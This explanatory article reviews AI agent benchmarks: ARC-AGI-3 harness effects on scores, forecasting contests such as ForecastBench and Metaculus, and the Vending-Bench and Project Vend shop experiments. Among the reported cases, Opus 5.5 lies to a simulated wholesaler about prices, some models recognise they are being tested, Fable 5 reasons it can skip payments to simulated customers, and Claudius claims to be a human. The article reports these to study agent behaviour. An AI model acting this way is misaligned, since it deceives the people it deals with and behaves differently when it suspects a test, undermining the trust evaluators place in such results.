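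The foundation had seen something similar in its earlier puzzles, which represented colours as numbers. Gemini 3 matched each number to the right colour in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention colours or name the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. Memorising the public games would not be enough for a high score, but general practice at discovering rules in small grid games could still help a lot.

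### The same model at 99.9%

On the same day, ARC Prize also reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the same semi-private games with a different scaffold, the Provider Adapter harness.

A language model retains nothing between calls except what the software sends back to it. In July, OpenAI found two problems with how ARC Prize's software did this. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the public game vc33. A model taking as many actions would lose the record of its first experiments before it finished the level.

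Under the Standard harness, Astra had to choose what to write in visible notes to itself. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI offers to all its customers, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a process called compaction. Astra can then continue a line of thought instead of having to reconstruct it from its notes.

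| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each game is worth 1.8 percentage points, so the scores in the last column differ by less than two games. But under the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort. Astra could evidently infer nearly all of the rules, and most of its losses under the Standard harness seem to come from failing to carry its conclusions forward. Consistent with this, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses.

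Oddly, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves, but ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

The gap doesn't completely separate memory from inference. Saved reasoning contains conclusions as well as observations, and deciding what to write down is a skill that the Standard harness tests and the Provider Adapter largely bypasses. Better memory also wasn't enough for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra had the same two features when it scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games, so most of the difference must come from the model.

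### OpenAI's reading and ARC Prize's

OpenAI concludes that its earlier models' low scores were partly due to how they were tested. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so in its view a test without that feature measures a setup no customer would use. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra have since confirmed that the effect is large.

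ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

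ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of scaffolds in general. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University wrote one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A scaffold like that contains its designers' own ideas about how to play. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports them clearly.

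He also concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less fair. Comparisons on the Standard harness may not have been entirely fair either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, part of the jump from 7.8% to 30.16% is due to the interface.

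That article's headline makes a poor comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a similar error in TNW's earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

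### How far the skill extends

Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can now seek information efficiently when the feedback is reliable. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The count includes exploratory moves, so Astra cannot have succeeded by trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

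The comparison favours the model in that the score doesn't count how much it thinks between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

ARC Prize also observed Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate scaffold in which the model can write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of the patrols' movements, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

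ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can tell a wrong rule from bad luck, which several models did poorly in the reversal-learning experiments. It also has no opponents who adapt. The patrols in tu93 follow fixed rules, so a player who has worked out their route can rely on it. Mistakes do little harm because a player can restart a level, and every game has a definite goal that the player can recognise on reaching it.

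The grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka combines an undisclosed rule with noise, but the models they tested are older than those that made the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. Running Astra on the grid game with and without noise would show how much its ability to discover rules depends on reliable feedback.

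## Forecasting real events

ARC-AGI-3 was designed so that people could solve every game, but there is no guarantee that anyone can predict a real event. To predict in January how many cars Tesla will deliver that quarter, a forecaster has to decide which facts matter, find them, and allow for surprises that no research would reveal. The answer doesn't exist yet, so a model can't have memorised it.

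People who write forecasting questions still simplify the task a little by choosing events with a clear outcome and a deadline, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide what to ask.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 90% raises it to 0.25.

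Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose three people forecast whether ten bills will pass, and five do.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Bills that passed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| Cara | 100% for Ben's first five, 0% for the others | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.20 |

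Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which bills will pass. Ben is also calibrated, and he can tell likely bills from unlikely ones. Cara can tell them apart equally well but is overconfident. The Brier score combines the two qualities:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome variance

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate, here 50%. The outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three forecasters. Ana's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.25, Ben's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, and Cara's is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25.

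Software can correct Cara's forecasts by using her record on earlier questions to pull them towards 50%. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) applies a correction of this kind as its last step. No such correction would help Ana, who has no information to rescale. Ten forecasts are far too few to establish calibration. Even if each of Ben's first five bills had an 80% chance of passing, exactly four would pass only 41% of the time.

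### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that generates its own questions about the future and compares language models with people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the version the institute released in October 2025.

Every two weeks, models receive 500 yes/no questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software writes by filling templates with data on subjects such as share prices, economic indicators and armed conflict. One asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would rise over the next year. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Some questions resolve within weeks and others take years, so the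 software updates the scores every night. A model joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

One of the two leaderboards, Baseline, tests models without search or other tools. The other, Tournament, allows any scaffold and gives models the current market forecast.

The human results come from 2024, when members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, answered 200 of the questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

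Newer models answer different questions from older ones, and these may be easier or harder, so the scores need an adjustment for difficulty. For market questions, the benchmark measures difficulty by the market's error. If the market gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, the market's squared error is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has an error of 0.25, which is 0.11 better than the market. If the market had given the event a 95% chance, the same forecast would have been about 0.25 worse than the market.

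Dataset questions have no market price. For these, a statistical model splits each error into three parts:

squared error = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

Models that answered both old and new questions make it possible to compare forecasters across the two sets. If superforecasters beat model A by 0.05 on the 2024 questions, and model B beats A by 0.04 on later ones, B is estimated to be 0.01 behind the superforecasters, even though they never answered the same questions. This assumes that A is equally good in both periods. If A's knowledge is out of date for the later questions, B's lead over A will be too large, and B will appear closer to the superforecasters than it is. The dataset prompts include the current value of whatever the question is about, which should limit this problem.

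### Parity, with a human score from 2024

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better). GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored 0.081. The public's median forecast dropped from second place to 22nd within a year as models overtook it.

Bastani and colleagues extended these trends to predict when models would match superforecasters. The last column of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

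| Questions | Projected parity (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | A system ranked above superforecasters for the first time in July 2026 |
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026 |

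The projections did well, though their intervals were so wide that they would have been hard to miss.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute published p-values rather than an interval for the gap. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test this noisy could miss a modest human lead. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, noted in early July that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall.

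These results also come from whole systems. Cassi's software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, then has several models make forecasts. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with a human score frozen in 2024. A few months earlier, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had pointed to a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. Those figures use the Brier Index, on which, according to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50% and a perfect forecast 100%. They correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

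That lead had disappeared by July, at least against Cassi's system, but the objection to the old baseline still applies. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment reports two further concerns from superforecasters. The first is that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Luck could explain a single success, but it is a less likely explanation for the 17 submissions that ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's early leaderboard for dataset questions. However, those submissions answer overlapping questions and may share underlying models. The second concern is that AI has an advantage on weather, sport and finance because of its access to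 data, not its judgement. That matters for a test of judgement, but much less to someone who just wants an accurate forecast.

### Teams of bots against teams of professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people more directly, by running tournaments in which both answer some of the same questions. It calls the AI systems "bots" and the people, whom it selects for their forecasting records, "Pros". In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

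Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median forecast. It picks the bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't get a bot into the team. The score for each yes/no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15. If it doesn't happen, they score +29. Zero means equal accuracy.

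| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and a p-value of 0.935, from which the score's interval is calculated. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%.

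The first comparison after the fourth tournament, at least two quarters later, showed that bots had closed most of their gap with people. Over the first four tournaments, the bots' scores had if anything got worse, and the intervals are wide enough that their true level could have been −15 throughout. An observer in mid-2025 could reasonably have concluded that bots had stopped gaining on people. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from noise.

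Individual Pros kept a clearer lead for longer. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four did.

Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which give each model the same prompt and a summary of the news. When Metaculus (2026) launched its model leaderboard in February, it projected that models using a standard prompt would pass the Pros in mid-2027. In the spring ranking, the bot with GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9 and GPT-5.2 with 8.6. OpenAI's o3, the oldest of the four, scored 8.5. Each score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the order of the top four is very weak evidence about progress.

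Simple bots used to be hard to beat. One came first among all bots in early 2025, and another came second in the following tournament. By spring 2026 none made the top ten, and hobbyists had built seven of the ten bots that did. The winner was GreeneiBot2, which its developer says ran several research processes in parallel, used news services and AI search tools, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question, and combined several forecasts. Metaculus doesn't attribute the win to any particular part of this method. Changing only the search provider made no clear difference in Metaculus's tests.

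### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants scored more for forecasts that were closer to the truth and that they had held for longer.

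Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in under 150 hours. He spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The article doesn't describe the bot's design or give its winning margin, so readers can't tell from his win which additions to a base model work.

The runner-up came from Mantic, a London company that adapts other developers' models and tests changes on past events. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's chief executive mentions the Colombian presidential election, in which Mantic gave the eventual winner a chance of about 40% when the consensus was about 30%. Mantic's squared error was 0.36 and the consensus's was 0.49. If the candidate had lost, the errors would have been 0.16 and 0.09, and Mantic would have scored worse than the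 consensus. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so a few results like this can change the order at the top.

The Cup is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and its scoring favours anyone who can update dozens of forecasts around the clock. Still, more than one AI system did well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places late in the contest and that Preseen had come third in the spring Cup. The author attributes this largely to research speed. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Its weaknesses include overconfidence and trouble reading some web pages.

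### Leaked answers and copied prices

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test systems on questions whose outcomes are already known and try to hide everything published after the questions were asked. Answers can still leak through search results or training data, making a system appear to predict outcomes it has already read about.

The system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The paper puts leakage at 1.65% of search results, but a system may read many results for each question. If it reads 20 and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9835²⁰, or 28%. Leaks that removed the error on 3% of questions would account for the difference between 0.108 and 0.111. *AIA Forecaster* also reports a live test on 64 prediction-market questions, where no outcome could leak, but considers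 the sample too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

Training data is harder to check. FutureSearch, another company that sells AI forecasts, looked for leakage in a test where models forecast from a past date. Most of the wins it examined came from correctly forecasting that something was unlikely to happen before a deadline, and a sample of the model's searches contained no terms that became relevant only later. But Claude Opus 5's training data ended closer to the test dates than that of older models, and the company couldn't rule out that this helped it choose better searches, even if the data revealed no outcomes. Such an advantage would make newer models look better at forecasting than they are.

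ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leaked outcomes by using only questions about future events, but they can't entirely prevent a model from copying someone else's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying the market price is a sensible way to get a good score, but it hides changes in the model's own ability. On market questions, the best models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when the prompt included prices, and by 0.036 when they had neither prices nor tools. Withholding the price doesn't prevent copying once a system can search, because it can look the price up. This makes it harder to interpret Cassi's lead on market questions, which the institute regards as the better test of judgement about one-off events.

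### Related questions and combined forecasts

Five hundred questions may contain much less evidence than the number suggests. If share prices fall sharply, a forecaster who expected them to rise will be wrong about dozens of companies at once. For groups of *m* questions whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard approximation is

effective number = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 250 questions fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they are equivalent to about 68 independent questions (250 ÷ 3.7). Treating all 250 as independent would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

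In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts he spoke to think the forecasters' method is sound, because AI capabilities rise together and so the many misses amount to a single one. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, doesn't suit a field that changes so fast.

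Combining forecasts also makes AI systems and people harder to compare, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A bot that runs several models has this advantage over a person working alone, as in the Metaculus Cup. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of many superforecasters' forecasts, and the Metaculus team scores pool forecasts within each side.

Metaculus measured how much pooling forecasts helps the bots. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots didn't help because the extra ones were worse. In summer, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for the best ten. Pooling explains some of the bots' strength, but the best single bot in spring was still much closer to the Pros than the whole bot team had been a year earlier.

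### From probabilities to decisions

Someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would follow from each, and a good forecast of what will happen may not tell them. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead people about causes. A weak economy can bring the opposition to power and then persist, so "the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins" doesn't mean that the opposition would weaken it. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study this, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. AI forecasts over decades remain almost untested.

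A forecaster with the right probabilities can still act on them badly. Suppose two bettors repeatedly bet at even odds on events they correctly believe are 60% likely. Every bet has a positive expected value. If the first bettor stakes 20% of their money each time, they can expect long-run growth of about 2% a bet, since 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.02. If the second stakes half each time, they will typically lose about 3% a bet, since 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = −0.034, and will almost certainly lose nearly all their money if they keep betting.

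Stair AI (2026) reports a similar gap among 56 AI agents that bet on the football World Cup through the prediction market Polymarket. Over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have made more money if they had sized their bets according to their own stated probabilities. This fits the earlier findings that models often fail to act on their own beliefs in simple games and bandit problems. But the evidence comes from a press release by a company that sells tools for auditing agents' reasoning. The agents also bet on the same matches, so a few surprising results could have affected many of them.

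The company also reports that in 24% of bets, agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sound. If an agent gives the favourite a 60% chance and the market price implies 70%, a contract that pays $1 if the favourite doesn't win costs about 30 cents but is worth 40 cents to that agent.

Profits from real trading are even harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. Preseen missed the Cup's top five, but one of its developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but the best returns on any market will include some from people who took enormous risks and were lucky.

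## Running a shop in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business to see how language models cope with months of decisions that affect one another. Unlike a forecaster, who can start afresh on each question, a shopkeeper who orders too much has less cash for every later order. One who runs out of stock loses sales that never appear in the records.

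### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers and orders by email, and the goods reach its storage room a few days later. A second AI agent stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash for the first. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price.

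For each product, GPT-4o also picks three numbers that the agent never sees: a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react to price. If the elasticity is −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. The software then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. Sales cannot exceed the stock in the machine, so an agent that sells all ten of its cans can't tell whether ten people or twenty wanted one.

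Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms after making an attractive offer, and reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is only the bank balance at the end of the year, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

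### One order of Red Bull

In its best run on the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was short of cash and changed an order to 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each. It had 46 cans left and was selling 6 or 7 a day, with peaks of 8 to 10 at weekends.

Whether 46 cans would last depended mainly on the delivery. Suppose each can sells for $3, at a profit of $1.05, and customers arrive independently at an average of 6.5 a day.

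| Delivery time | Expected demand before it arrives | Chance of running out | Average profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19.5 cans | almost 0 | $0 |
| 7 days | 45.5 cans | 43% | $2.60 |
| 10 days | 65 cans | 99% | $20 |

Random demand costs little here, but a three-day delay costs ten days' worth of fees. A sensible agent therefore orders early or keeps a second supplier. For most of the year, spare cans are an inexpensive way to avoid running out because they will sell eventually, though they tie up cash that could buy something else.

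At the end of the year in Vending-Bench 2, however, the agent loses the full $1.95 cost of each unsold can, so an extra can is worth stocking only if its chance of selling is above 1.95 ÷ (1.95 + 1.05) = 65%. The agent should therefore stock 43 cans for the final week, slightly fewer than the expected demand. Under the original scoring, leftover cans would have kept their wholesale value, so the agent could have overstocked without penalty.

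### Large differences between runs

Each model had five runs on the original version. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Units sold in the run with fewest sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

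The human player had five hours and no earlier experience of the task, so $844 is a beginner's score. Sonnet averaged far more, but its worst runs were much worse than the human's. The averages also make the models' results look better because they include unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

Random demand explains hardly any of this variation. Sonnet sold 1,560 items on average. If customers arrive independently, chance typically changes a total of that size by about 40 items, or 2.5%. Sonnet's decisions must account for most of the difference between a run with no sales and one with thousands of dollars in stock.

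### How one delivery could end a business

Most of the collapses began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to restock the machine. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited and checked again, but the models often responded as if something much worse had happened.

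Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 days. The model had also got the bankruptcy rule wrong, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business. It announced that it was closing down, and when its account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. Over the following weeks it cut the deadline in its legal threats from 30 days to one second. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

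These errors were about hidden information, not chance. The agent could have found out whether a delivery had arrived by checking the storage room again, much as the agent in the tiger problem can listen again before opening a door. Sonnet handled the random part of the job well enough in its best run, where it noticed that sales rose at weekends.

Limited memory might explain the failures, because the agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had to save anything older in notes. Backlund and Petersson doubt that long inputs were the cause. Across nine models, the day memory filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. This is decent evidence that the models weren't simply confused by too much text. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because forgetting starts only once memory is full, and seven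 of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point.

### Balances on Vending-Bench 2

The leaderboard averages five runs per model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each model in its title. The score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*. The scores for the two newest models come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news outlet's report on Andon Labs' results.

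| Model | Released | Average final balance | ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | just under $5,500 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | $9,047 | $1,604 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | by September 2026 | $14,428 | |
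| Grok 4.7 | by September 2026 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | $16,484 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 | |

The best score roughly tripled in a year. Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 is too large to be luck, whether the ± figures are standard deviations between runs or standard errors of the average. Its lead over Opus 5 is clear if they are standard deviations but borderline if they are standard errors. Carbon leads Astra by less than $1,000, which could easily be noise. At launch, Google restricted Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), so few outsiders could check the result then.

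In September, Andon Labs estimated that record earnings were rising by $822 a month, based on a line fitted through the models that set a new record. Records can't fall, and the line leaves out models that didn't set one. Opus 5.5 and both Fable models earned less than Opus 5, which beat the older Opus 4.7 by only $245. The record is clearly rising, but a newer model from the same company may well earn less than an older one.

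Even Carbon's result is probably far from the best possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, almost four times Carbon's balance. The estimate does not come from actual play, so it is better evidence that models can improve than that humans outperform them.

More runs would narrow the uncertainty, but a simulated year costs $810 in model usage fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Short service tasks are much cheaper to repeat, so they are better suited to testing whether a model succeeds every time.

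### From collapse to thinner profits

None of the models in the September top ten can have gone broke in any of its five runs, because each model's ± figure was below 19% of its average. If one run had ended near zero, the standard error would have been more than a fifth of the average even if the other four had finished level, and the standard deviation would have been larger still. In the original study, every model went broke in at least one run. Andon Labs adds that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

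Models still lose track of facts. Andon Labs found that they misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the correct one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Such mistakes now seem more likely to reduce profits than to end the business.

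Claude Fable 5.2 kept poor records and was too cautious. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the model's reluctance to take risks. How much each weakness lowered the score is unknown, and a final balance can't separate their effects. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes the same criticism of final outcomes in general and also scores parts of the work separately.

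### Knowing that the shop is not real

Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. This gave it the structure of demand but not the values, and it finished twelfth. It also correctly suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints had been staged, but it still needed another supplier.

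The problem goes beyond one model. A slide from a talk by Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that reasons this way may behave better or worse in a real shop.

Some of the profits also come from deceiving the simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and hadn't got. The wholesaler matched the $1.00 price, but a real one might have asked to see an invoice. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, however. Andon Labs found that Astra never lied, and it earned far more than Opus 5.5.

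### A real shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs provided the equipment and software, and people stocked the shelves. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system.

In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Claudius gave discounts too readily and sold goods below cost, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. These losses had little to do with random demand. Claudius could have looked up what a cube cost, but it tended to agree when customers asked for a lower price. For a time it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

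For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also changed much of the scaffold:

- The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost.
- Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser and keep records of customers and orders.
- It could take payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
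- A second agent, called Seymour Cash, managed it, and a third handled custom merchandise.

The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius also made promises it could keep.

The manager, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with each of these the shop lost the entire revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash approved about eight of every nine requests to treat customers leniently. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

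Both agents remained easy to manipulate. An employee offered to fix the price of a large quantity of onions in advance, and Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. The shop had just found quotes of 50 to 80 cents. At 80 cents it would have owed $60, and it asked for no fee for taking this risk. The plan ended when someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager.

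### What the real shop can establish

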